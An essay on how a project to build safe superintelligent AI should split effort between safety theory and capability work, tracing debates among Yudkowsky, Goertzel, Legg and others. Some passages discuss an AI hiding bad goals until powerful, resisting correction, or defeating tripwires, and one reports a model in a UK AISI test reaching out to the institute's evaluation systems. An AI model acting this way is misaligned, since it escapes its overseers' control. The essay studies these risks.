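# Safety theory or capability first: how a project to build safe superintelligent AI should divide its effort

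## What is the choice, and who has faced it?

Superintelligent AI can outperform people at practically every intellectual task, including designing AI. A group that wants to build it safely has to make AI that capable and also understand it well enough to be confident that it will act for humanity's good. Time that researchers spend on one of these goals is not available for the other. The order also matters, because once a system is smarter than its builders, they may have no chance to correct it.

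People first argued about this choice in a small circle around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Institute never had anything close to a working general AI, so for years the argument was about plans. Now the companies that have to decide how much to understand first are already building. They spend billions of dollars on training AI systems that write much of the companies' code and do a growing part of the research behind their own successors.

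### The terms

"Friendly AI" is the Singularity Institute's name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to any AI able to make real-world plans and to every later, smarter version of that AI. Covering later versions is the demanding part, because a safeguard might hold for a while only because the AI isn't smart enough to get around it or believes something false. Yudkowsky did not accept such safeguards as a solution because they will fail as the AI improves.

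Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. A typical task is to build an intelligent debugger, which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed as an early product. It would help people find faults in their software and so make software cheaper to write. Safety theory is an understanding of AI goals and behaviour good enough to say in advance why a system will be safe. A typical task, which Yudkowsky sets himself on his personal website, is to describe formally how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. If an AI is going to rewrite its own code, its builders would like to know whether its goals will survive. Researchers can also do empirical safety research, which means testing, training and inspecting existing AI systems, but in 2000 there was almost nothing to test.

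A self-improving AI improves its own design or builds its successors. Early texts call the first version a seed AI. Yudkowsky's seed AI in the *Plan* begins dumber than a human, redesigns itself to become smarter, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues past the human level. The best existing example he could give was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown some originality in game-playing and chip design.

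Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It lasts hours to months in a hard takeoff and years in a soft one. Much of the disagreement over safety comes from different expectations about which will happen, since a soft takeoff would leave the builders some time to notice that they had got the AI's goals wrong.

Last, a generic project is one that aims to build general, self-improving AI without designing it around a safety theory. Its builders may still care a great deal about safety and expect to work it out as they go.

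### The options

If a project puts theory first, nobody in the group builds a general AI until the safety theory is done. Members may still study how minds and learning programs work, but only to learn something for the theory. The obvious drawback is that somebody less careful may finish a general AI while the group is still working on the theory.

Supporters of parallel development want safety and capability work to advance together, each informing the other. They assume that nobody can work out what makes a mind safe without studying at least parts of one. Their approach also depends on those parts staying harmless long enough for researchers to learn from them.

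A third group could build the capable system first and add safety afterwards. This makes sense if safety is a small part of the job, or if it becomes much easier once the system exists. It makes very little sense if the choice of goals affects the design from the start, or if a hard takeoff leaves no time to add safety later.

The remaining option is to build nothing yet. A theory-first group also delays building, but it restrains only itself and still intends to build superintelligent AI eventually. Building nothing yet protects people only if everyone else holds back too, so it requires laws or treaties. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a well-known case for this in 2000, calling it "relinquishment" and applying it to nanotechnology and other technologies as well as AI.

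### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky has held several of these positions in turn, and because he published at every stage it is possible to follow the reasons.

At first, Yudkowsky argued only for speed. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message announcing two of his essays, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one. He assumed in those years that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, in which case a superintelligence would need no safety theory.

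By 2000 he also had a reason for the hurry. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, to lead quickly to weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought the world was on course for that. In the *Plan* he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010. He expected AI about ten years later, around 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, around 2040. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and speed up, whereas uploading was too far off to catch up. He therefore aimed for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

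Nearly everything in the *Plan* is capability work. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write an open-source AI architecture called Aicore and a new programming language for it called Flare. He then wanted a commercial industry to grow around AI programming tools, so that other people would pay for most of the progress. He estimated that the project would need around $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

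The *Plan* also has a decision rule, and it shows where the trouble lay. List the possible futures F, and for each action A compute

V(A) = Σ P(F | A) × V(F),

that is, the value of each future times its probability if one takes the action, added up. Then take the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky's illustration had one action leading to nanotechnological war with probability 30% and to the Singularity with probability 50%, and another with 20% and 45%. (He admitted that he never did the sums himself and used only rules of thumb that he had drawn from them.) Which action is better depends on how bad the war is compared with how good the Singularity is. There is only one entry for the Singularity, though, and he wrote that humanity could not afford to be picky "at all" about which kind it got.

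If instead only one superintelligence in ten were friendly and the other nine were as deadly as the war, the first action would give a 5% chance of a good outcome and a 75% chance of ruin, and the second would give 4.5% and 60.5%. Most of the benefit of reaching superintelligence sooner would become harm. These figures are invented, but Yudkowsky's later changes of position are essentially about this added possibility that a superintelligence would be unfriendly.

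In June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI could turn out hostile or indifferent, and that the damage had no upper limit. He still argued against slowing down. His main argument was that as computers get faster, building an AI takes less cleverness, until eventually any good hacker can do it. Faster computers don't make a workable theory of Friendliness any easier to find, so waiting would leave the building to less able people without making it safer. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI first became computationally feasible.

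Yudkowsky also thought that safety would add little work. Even a project racing for the Singularity should spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a rival who skipped it would gain no great advantage. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the estimate covers the hours needed to code a Friendly design and teach it its content, but leaves out the years that somebody might need to find a design that works. On the same page, Yudkowsky allowed that Friendly AI might take great depth of understanding, even compared with AI itself.

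In the 2001 text, he also rejected the option of building nothing. He argued that there is no "we" that could relinquish AI. A ban would bind some countries at most, computing power would keep growing, and the technology would go to whoever did not comply. He preferred what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to come first and accelerating it.

A more general idea of intelligence overturned this position. According to Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the idea came to him while he was writing a science fiction story about a physical device that forces certain outcomes to happen. The device gave him a third case to compare with human intelligence and natural selection, and he saw that all three are optimization processes, which push the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. An artificial one needs a model that links actions to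 outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes just as competently, and nothing in the machinery ensures that the ranking is kind.

He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, so far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and wiped out humanity in the process.

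In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he decided he had to stop, and to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". Such admissions put someone who hopes to build AI at a disadvantage, he remarked, because funders and colleagues respect people who have code, or who at least promise to write some as soon as the money comes. The essay mostly addresses an argument he had once used himself, that if you delay for the sake of safety, projects that care nothing for safety will beat you. He now thought this made the wrong comparison, because a project could be better than all its rivals, with excellent reasons for every risk it took, and still kill everyone, just as a good argument for stepping on a piece of ground does not remove the landmine. He concluded that, given his ignorance, the only rule that would have saved him was to refuse to proceed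 until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

I see no reason to doubt the outline of this account, although it is a memoir written about six years later to teach a lesson. Yudkowsky concedes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. But surviving documents from 2000 and 2001 support what he says about his earlier positions, and on his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or before completely obsolete.

 

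It is weaker as an argument for putting theory first. One fatal design shows that confidence and good intentions are not enough, but it doesn't show that a finished theory is necessary. Showing that would take a technical argument about how small a target good goals are.

### Goertzel and Legg

Others in the same circle drew different conclusions. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared. By 2008 he was also the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a university profile page. He had started OpenCog, an open-source framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* lists the Institute as a founding sponsor, and in January 2008 the Institute began paying for one full-time engineer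 and one part-time developer. Yudkowsky's own organisation was therefore funding capability work when he published his essay that September explaining why he had given it up.

Goertzel (2010) made the disagreement public in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. He accepted that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but rejected the stronger claim that building it without a design for provable safety would very probably end the human race. He complained that he could find no clear written argument for that claim.

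In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the AI company DeepMind about two years later, argued against working on safety theory first. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that solved Friendliness before building AGI was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome, but granted that thinking about AGI designs might yield an insight that the safety theory needs.

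Legg's objection about concrete designs supports parallel development whoever is ahead. His objection about timing can equally support an attempt to slow everybody down, and MIRI has since taken that position. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in capability and keep the AI applications that are already safe. The proposal would still have to overcome Yudkowsky's 2001 objection that no "we" exists with the power to stop everyone.

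## Does safety theory have to be finished before anyone builds?

The argument for finishing the theory first rests on four claims. Only a small fraction of possible AI designs would be safe. Safety depends on the whole design, so builders can't add it at the end. A hard takeoff leaves no time to correct a mistake. And nobody can undo the mistake afterwards, because a superintelligent AI with bad goals would have the motive and the means to keep them. If all this is true, builders have to know that their design is safe before they run it.

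The argument for finishing safety theory first depends mostly on the claims about time and permanence. A small target alone only makes the job hard, and people often hit small targets by missing, seeing how far off they were and trying again.

### A small target

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the Singularity Institute's reasons for thinking that few of the goals an AI could have would be safe for people. An AI with almost any goal could be dangerous without hating people, because it could find another use for the energy and materials they need to survive. Human values are also more complicated than introspection reveals, and an AI's values have to be able to change. An AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, yet most random changes to its values would make them worse.

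A sceptic commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* pointed out that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts don't fly, which matters little to someone planning a flight. That is fair, because AI builders also work towards a goal rather than picking a design at random. But aircraft designers have a theory of flight, and they learned much of it from crashes. So it matters whether AI builders can work accurately enough without a theory, and whether they could recover from a failure.

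Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, used a code-breaking analogy to argue that trying hard is not enough. He was answering Legg, who wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible because he would rather see a machine that will only probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly will. Suppose you need a 150-bit key, a string of 150 ones and zeros, and have worked out 100 of them. At the last minute you find ten more. Your chance of guessing the remaining 40 is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The extra ten bits made you about a thousand times more likely to succeed, but you will still almost certainly fail.

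The analogy only works if a nearly correct key is worthless. Some near misses in an AI's goals probably are worthless, but it is much less obvious that all are. If an AI gave humanity a tenth of what it could have had, that would be a terrible waste but still far better than extinction. The analogy also assumes that wrong guesses give no information. If the lock clicked whenever a bit was right, you could find the last 40 bits in at most 40 tries. Experiments on AI systems too weak to do harm might provide some of that feedback.

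Nesov was willing to act without certainty, though people often read the theory-first position as demanding it. He counted a plan with a known 1% chance of success as a design for Friendly AI, though a poor one, and would have used it if disaster was otherwise 99.9% probable. But the 1% had to come from understanding the problem. He thought a known 1% would be rare, because anyone who understood the problem well enough to establish that figure could probably go on to reach 99%.

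### Why not add a safety module?

Yudkowsky replied to Legg that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself, not a module. If an AI makes plans to reach a goal and a separate module blocks the harmful ones, the planner still has its original goal, so it keeps looking for plans that get the same result and pass the check. As the planner becomes smarter, it will find more of these plans, but the check will still be only as good as its writers could make it.

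Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to choose an AI that prefers to be friendly, so that it wouldn't need to be restrained. They compared it to Gandhi, who didn't want to kill people and so would have refused a pill that made him want to. Similarly, an AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself should usually refuse changes that would spoil its goals. This helps if the goals are good, but if they are slightly wrong, the AI would also resist its builders' attempts to correct them.

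In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that he knew of no technique for turning a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. He did not rule one out, but he thought it too optimistic to count on one. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, offered an imperfect comparison to autopilot software, which engineers have to build for safety from the beginning. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook reports Yudkowsky's view that friendliness should be part of the design from the start, and adds that designers should recognise that their own designs may be flawed.

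If this is right, a project can't divide the work into an AI team and a safety team that joins later. Yudkowsky described Friendly AI research as AGI research with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. Legg replied that this made Yudkowsky's group even less likely to finish first, because it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods.

### A billion changes

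A seed AI would change its own code many times on the way to superintelligence. The Institute's 2010 paper mentions a million changes, one after the other, none of which may be catastrophic. Yudkowsky later spoke of a billion. Suppose that each change has a small chance p of damaging the AI's goals, independently of all the others. The goals then survive N changes with probability

(1 − p)^N.

| Chance of damage per change | Goals survive a million changes | Goals survive a billion changes |
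|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (10^-8) | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion (10^-12) | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A failure rate of one in 100 million per change would be superb in most engineering, but here it makes failure almost certain. Testing can't show that the rate is low enough. If a team observed a billion changes without damage, it still couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a failure chance of three in a billion per change. At that rate, the goals would have a 5% chance of surviving the next billion changes. A much smarter AI would also be making the later changes, so the earlier ones would not be a fair sample.

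This is why Yudkowsky wanted something close to proof at each step. He thought it possible because a computer chip does almost exactly what its code specifies, so one can reason about a program in a way one can't reason about the weather. The proof would cover what the AI is trying to do, but not how things turn out. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the difference with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved from its code that it would win, but an inspection might have shown that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones.

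A proof can be wrong, but if all billion changes rely on the same proof, an error in it is one shared risk rather than a billion separate ones. If a team is justifiably 90% sure of its proof, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving, however many changes follow. So Yudkowsky can ask for proof without promising perfect safety, which he has said was never the goal.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to work out what such an AI would look like. Their "tiling" agents approve successors very similar to themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest rule lets an agent build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal. But the successor will also act on proofs, so the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system,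 the agent has to prove within that system that the system's own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, shows that this is impossible in any consistent system of the necessary strength. The agent can therefore trust only successors that reason in a weaker system, and after enough generations the system can't be weakened any further. The paper offers technical workarounds in simple settings but leaves the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI must.

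The billion-step calculation depends heavily on the changes failing independently. Suppose instead that a design has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and that a design without the flaw makes only safe changes. Then the goals have a 90% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. A commenter on the 2013 exchange in which Yudkowsky gave the billion figure made roughly this point, and added that ten good changes in a row would then be evidence against at least the kind of flaw that shows up often. Failure chances can also shrink as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If they are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to little more than 1%, even over an infinite number of changes.

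Correction helps too. Another commenter objected that a bug in the first design might survive until the fourth or tenth generation, but that somebody or something would then fix it. If the chance of damage is 10^-8 per change and a check catches 99.99% of the damage in time, the effective rate drops to 10^-12 and the goals are again 99.9% likely to survive. But an AI with damaged goals will judge its next change by those goals, and a bug in the part that looks for bugs may lead it to add more. So the correction has to come from outside the damaged part, probably from people, who will need time to do it.

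### Time to correct a mistake

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected little time. They argued that by the time somebody writes the right software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason for progress to slow near the human level, since humans are just the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest that could. The Alignment Forum's entry on *recursive self improvement* quotes Yudkowsky's stronger claim that an AI that improves itself should "either flatline or blow up", and that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

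This seems too strong. Let I stand for the AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k,

where c sets the overall speed and k describes how much ability helps in producing more ability. If k is above 1, growth does blow up after a finite time. If k is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, which might be a week or three years depending on c. And for any k between 0 and 1 it keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A gradual takeoff therefore fits a wide range of values. Real progress may well come in jumps, for instance when new software suddenly makes use of spare hardware, and then a smooth curve is a poor guide. But that is a reason to take a hard takeoff seriously, not a reason to treat it as the only possibility.

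We would still need a theory in a soft takeoff. One commenter in the 2013 discussion argued that slow, badly understood AIs would still end up in control in the long run, and that nobody can debug them without knowing what the right behaviour is. If so, the theory has to exist before people lose control. This is a much weaker requirement than finishing it before anyone builds, because people could lose control years after the first general AI.

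Whether a mistake is permanent also depends on whether the builders are still in control. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggested a roll-back system that would let the builders restore an earlier version if anything went wrong. This works as long as they notice the problem and are still able to restore that version. The Institute's 2010 paper gives a reason they might not notice. An AI with bad goals could imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because being destroyed early would stop it from achieving those goals. Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence of good goals, and the builders would discover the problem too late to fix it.

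### Ten per cent against sixteen

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), accepted many of the Institute's worries but thought it was relying too heavily on theory. They argued that teams willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would probably build AGI sooner. The Institute's proof might also contain an error, and even a correct proof would describe an ideal design, while the program people actually ran would be full of practical compromises. Real AIs would need imperfect safeguards in any case, so they thought somebody should work on them.

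They give a numerical example. If a group has a 10% chance of achieving a perfectly safe design, its overall chance of safety is 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10. If it aims for a design that is only 40% safe, and has a 40% chance of achieving that, its overall chance is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so the less ambitious plan gives the better chance of safety.

Fox and Sotala conceded that the answer would change if a hard takeoff were certain and immediate. Imperfect methods would then be hopeless, and a pure theory would be worth pursuing even if it were unlikely to succeed. But they didn't think anyone could be that certain, and said that an intuitive estimate of 99% should usually be read as 70%.

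Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% is an illusion. He had heard many safety ideas whose inventors might have given them a 40% chance, and he was sure that none would work. He argued that people who are content with 40% never examine the problem closely enough to discover that their real chance is about zero. In his example, a builder might feel reasonably good about a process in which each change has an independent 1 in 100 million chance of damaging the AI's goals. Over a billion changes, the chance that the goals stay undamaged is about 0.005%.

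The ranking flips quite easily. If the real safety of the imperfect design is s, the plan is worth 0.40 × s, which is less than 0.10 whenever s is below 25%. Someone who thinks a design is 40% safe doesn't have to be very overconfident for the theory to be the better bet. But the 10% is also a guess, and people who work on a theory can be overconfident about finishing it.

The group can pursue both plans, as Fox and Sotala wanted. Suppose it uses the theory if the theory is ready in time, and otherwise falls back on the imperfect design. With their figures the chance of safety is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24%. Even if s is only 10%, the total is 13.6%, still better than the 10% from theory alone. In that case, moving people to the fallback could lower the chance of finishing the theory from 10% to about 6% before the combined plan became worse than theory alone. Yudkowsky puts s at roughly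 zero, and if s is zero, any time spent on the fallback is wasted. His argument for zero is convincing for a billion independent risks, but much less so for a system that people inspect and repair between changes.

Yudkowsky's practical advice holds up better. He told people who wanted to add safety to somebody else's AI to isolate one part of the problem and ask how they could solve it and how they would know they had. This is good advice for anyone working on safety, with or without a finished theory. He expected people who followed it to give up on add-on safety before long, because it would start to look harder than building the rest of the AI themselves.

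### Layers of safeguards

Someone in the same discussion asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong, and another commenter proposed many levels of security, so that an error in one would not bring down the whole system. The worry about faulty proofs was reasonable. A cryptography researcher in the thread described a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

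Yudkowsky accepted some of these safeguards, but only as a fallback. One is a tripwire, a piece of code that suspends the AI if, say, it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. Another is having people watch for warning signs that nobody knows how to write down as code. He thought these safeguards were useful because they might reveal a bad approach early enough for the team to abandon it. He thought it suicidal to fix the symptom instead and then announce that the AI was back on track. For tripwires to remain in place while the AI rewrites itself, the AI also has to prefer being suspended and examined to carrying on, and nobody knew how to give it that preference.

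How much the layers help depends on whether their failures are independent. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous AIs and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three, but if one trick defeats all of them, 10% do. One participant was virtually certain that a smarter-than-human AI would find such a trick, and his opponent complained that this gave the AI magical powers. Neither could settle the question by argument. Still, a well-made extra layer should at least do no harm unless it tempts people to run an AI they otherwise wouldn't, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

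*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Wei Dai, 2012) considers whether people could skip the problem of goals and just make their computers secure against hostile AIs. Dai imagined a robot servant that an unfriendly AI had subtly altered, so that it serves that AI's interests while believing it still serves its owner. To say that the robot is no longer secure, you have to say what its goals were supposed to be. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving Friendliness. Ordinary security still stops ordinary attacks, but it doesn't seem to remove the need for safety theory.

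### What applies to trained neural networks

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, enormous collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the system performs well. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes Yudkowsky's description of a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding and self-modification. Neural networks don't fit that description, because no programmer writes their goals into them and nobody can yet read those goals reliably from the numbers. A chip runs a network as predictably as any other program, but that predictability is little help in proving something about the network if we can't write down the statement to be proved.

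In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone in the AGI field was rushing to write code without looking for a theory precise enough for stable self-improvement. He thought these researchers were harmless individually, but as a group they could keep and share their lucky successes. They might eventually produce an AI, with about as much precise control over it as natural selection had over the human mind. This is an unkind but fairly accurate description of how researchers arrived at today's networks.

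The billion-change calculation fits them badly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to any process in which one AI helps to create the next, even if humans still do almost all the work. The steps that matter are then whole generations of AI systems. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of losing the right goals, those goals have an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations. If the chance of loss is 10%, their chance of surviving falls to 12%. Those risks are serious, but people could measure failure rates of that size and try to reduce them, unlike a rate of one in a trillion. Successive systems also share much of their training method, so their failures are probably correlated. A good record would therefore be some evidence that the method works, though a flaw that appears only in very capable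 systems could be present in every earlier generation without anyone noticing.

The general requirement remains if AI systems take over the design of their successors. Abram Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* (around 2025) that the highly intelligent AI systems of the foreseeable future must both start out with safe properties and have no motive to remove them, either by modifying themselves or by manipulating people into doing it. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, addressing the part of the problem that the 2013 work left open. These results concern idealised agents and fall far short of a guarantee about a trained network.

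Trained networks also change the problem of hitting the small target. Yudkowsky and colleagues already thought that an AI might have to learn human values by studying people, because nobody could program them in. Networks trained on human writing learn a great deal about what people value. But as a commenter in the 2013 discussion put it, an AI that learns what its makers intended has learned a fact, like the mass of the Moon, and that fact doesn't automatically become its goal. For trained networks, then, describing good values is less difficult than making the system act on them, including in situations its training didn't cover.

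Developers also first train a network to be capable and then train it further to behave well, which is roughly the approach Yudkowsky thought too optimistic in 2013. The later training adjusts the same numbers that produce the abilities, so it isn't quite a separate module. But it is still much closer to adding safety to a finished system than to designing for safety from the beginning, and if the whole-design claim is right, its effects should fail under enough pressure.

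The two sides disagree most about how long developers will be able to correct their mistakes. So far, people have decided when to train each new system, and they have been able to withdraw or retrain one that behaved badly. While that lasts, the theory-first argument doesn't show that building such systems is a fatal mistake. The argument is much stronger for a system that could prevent its own correction, or that could hide bad goals until it was able to. MIRI expects present methods to produce such a system. Developers who continue without a theory are relying on noticing the danger while they can still correct it.

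## Can safety be worked out alongside the system itself?

The case for parallel development starts from Shane Legg's 2008 objection to Yudkowsky that theorists without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. Legg gave no examples in his comment, but one is the problem of identifying an AI's goals. "Keep the goals stable" is a clear enough instruction if somebody wrote a goal into the AI's program. In a trained neural network, researchers first have to find out what, if anything, counts as the goal. Most of the Institute's formal work left out this problem by assuming a written goal.

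One commenter replied to Legg that a robust solution would have to cover the running program and even the hardware. If a numerical error could raise the value that an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50, a proof about the design on paper would give little assurance. On this view, finishing the theory means building the AGI. That may be right, but it also means theorists can't finish without a design. Another commenter hoped that if one group solved Friendliness while another built a powerful AGI, somebody could combine the results. That could work if the theory happened to fit the other group's design, but Legg doubted that it would.

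Fifteen years later, Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*, argued that a safe AGI needs an accurate picture of the world, robust reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. World knowledge, reasoning and understanding the specification are all capabilities, so he called capability and safety "very, very intertwined". A powerful agent that reasons badly will make dangerous mistakes that no competent person would make. A safe AGI therefore has to be capable in some respects, but more capability doesn't necessarily make an AI safer, because an AI can use a very good understanding of ethics to deceive people.

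### Advancing in step

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made a much fuller case for parallel development, based on their work on OpenCog. They thought a proof of Friendliness was probably out of reach because it would need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to define even human morality formally. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of the physical world too, and physics has no complete and consistent theory yet. Yudkowsky's narrower proof, about what the AI is trying to do, would avoid much of the difficulty with physics but would still need the definition. Goertzel and Pitt had the more modest goal of making AI systems significantly more likely than not to be Friendly.

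They recommended "measured co-advancement", in which AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics advance together. Progress should be slow enough that researchers can examine the data from each new level of intelligence, reconsider their ideas and change their designs before going further. They expected to revise many of their ideas, including those about self-improvement, which people liked to compare to a nuclear chain reaction although nobody had ever experimented with it. It might run into unforeseen bottlenecks or speed up in unforeseen ways. A theorist can list these possibilities but needs a working system to find out which are real.

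Goertzel and Pitt's own experiments were modest. They used OpenCog to control characters in a virtual world, and gave the characters demands such as energy, certainty and the company of others. They wanted to see how these demands interacted, and planned to have human players teach the characters how to behave. They did not yet know whether the experiments would lead to any general principles.

They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly and involve people closely. An AI that consults people and other AIs as it changes itself should be less likely to develop unpredictably. This is almost the opposite of "boxing", which means confining an AI and limiting its contact with the world. But as they acknowledged, the AI will only consult people if it has a strong built-in motivation to do so. Even parallel development therefore needs some of the safety theory first, because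 the builders would have to know how to create that motivation, and how to preserve it through the first changes, before self-improvement began.

It is less obvious how anyone could keep the pace slow. Goertzel and Pitt considered an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it, but they could not say how it would come to power ethically. In practice, they advised starting sooner. Hardware, programming tools and algorithms keep improving, so turning the same ideas into working systems would take longer in 2012 than in 2022, which would make it easier for theorists to keep up.

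Suppose that better tools double the speed of AGI work every two years, and that AGI needs 20 years of work at the 2012 speed. A project that starts in 2012 has, after T years, done

(2 / ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1)

years' worth of work, which reaches 20 after about six years. A project that starts in 2022 works 32 times as fast from the beginning and finishes in about seven months. So the early start gives theorists six years with increasingly capable systems instead of seven months. But AGI also arrives in 2018 rather than 2022, which leaves them six years altogether instead of ten and a half. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much theorists can do without systems to study, and that is what Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about in the first place.

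The calculation leaves out money. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting results to attract more resources for both ethics and AGI. If early success brings in enough money, the slow period ends sooner.

They also had no way of knowing whether OpenCog resembled the systems that would eventually matter. They recommended giving an AGI an explicit hierarchy of goals, which OpenCog was designed to have and today's networks lack. People who build a concrete design learn mostly about similar designs. Legg's objection is therefore a better argument for studying the leading kind of system than for building just any system early.

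### Keeping the self-improvement loop open

As a compromise, one participant in the online debate over the Institute's plans suggested building capable AIs but not letting them improve themselves until a safety proof exists. In this "open loop", the AIs may design better versions of themselves, but they give the code to researchers instead of running it. They also get no control over electronics factories or assembly robots, because they could use better hardware to improve themselves. Meanwhile, they work on the safety theory. The proposer guessed that if a few dozen smart people could solve it in a few decades, a few dozen AIs with IQs of around 200 might need only a year or so. People would then check the proof before letting the AIs improve themselves.

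The proposer thought this safer than building no AGI until the proof is done, because a project with capable AI has a better chance of staying ahead of reckless rivals. It would have to stay about a year ahead of a rival that closes the loop immediately. The proof is supposed to take about a year, so there is no margin. If people would need H years for the proof and the AIs work s times as fast, the project needs a lead of H/s years. If H is 20, a one-year lead is enough only if the AIs work 20 times as fast as people. If they work five times as fast, the proof takes four years, and a rival one year behind closes the loop three years before the proof is ready.

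Even this assumes that closing the loop doesn't help the rival much until its AI is well past the best humans. The proposer also expected the first rounds of software self-improvement to bring the biggest gains, which fits badly with that assumption. An open-loop project could make those gains too, but it would have to wait for people to review every new version.

Other participants asked how anyone would limit an AI's intelligence, or stop it from closing the loop itself through a security hole. Some recent tests justify the worry. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The test had a setup error and could not be solved, but one model kept trying. It ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which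 set off a security alert. The institute's security held, but the attempt came from a model that was only trying to finish a task.

The open loop is attractive because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But they still have to know that it proves the right thing, which requires the formal definition of Friendliness that Goertzel and Pitt thought so difficult. If the untrusted AIs also write the definition, checking the proof won't reveal a mistake in the definition.

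### How far safety training carries over

AI companies now practise a version of parallel development. They train a model, test it, look for the cause of any bad behaviour and change the training. Since they can't test every situation, this produces a safe model only if good behaviour carries over from the situations they train on to others.

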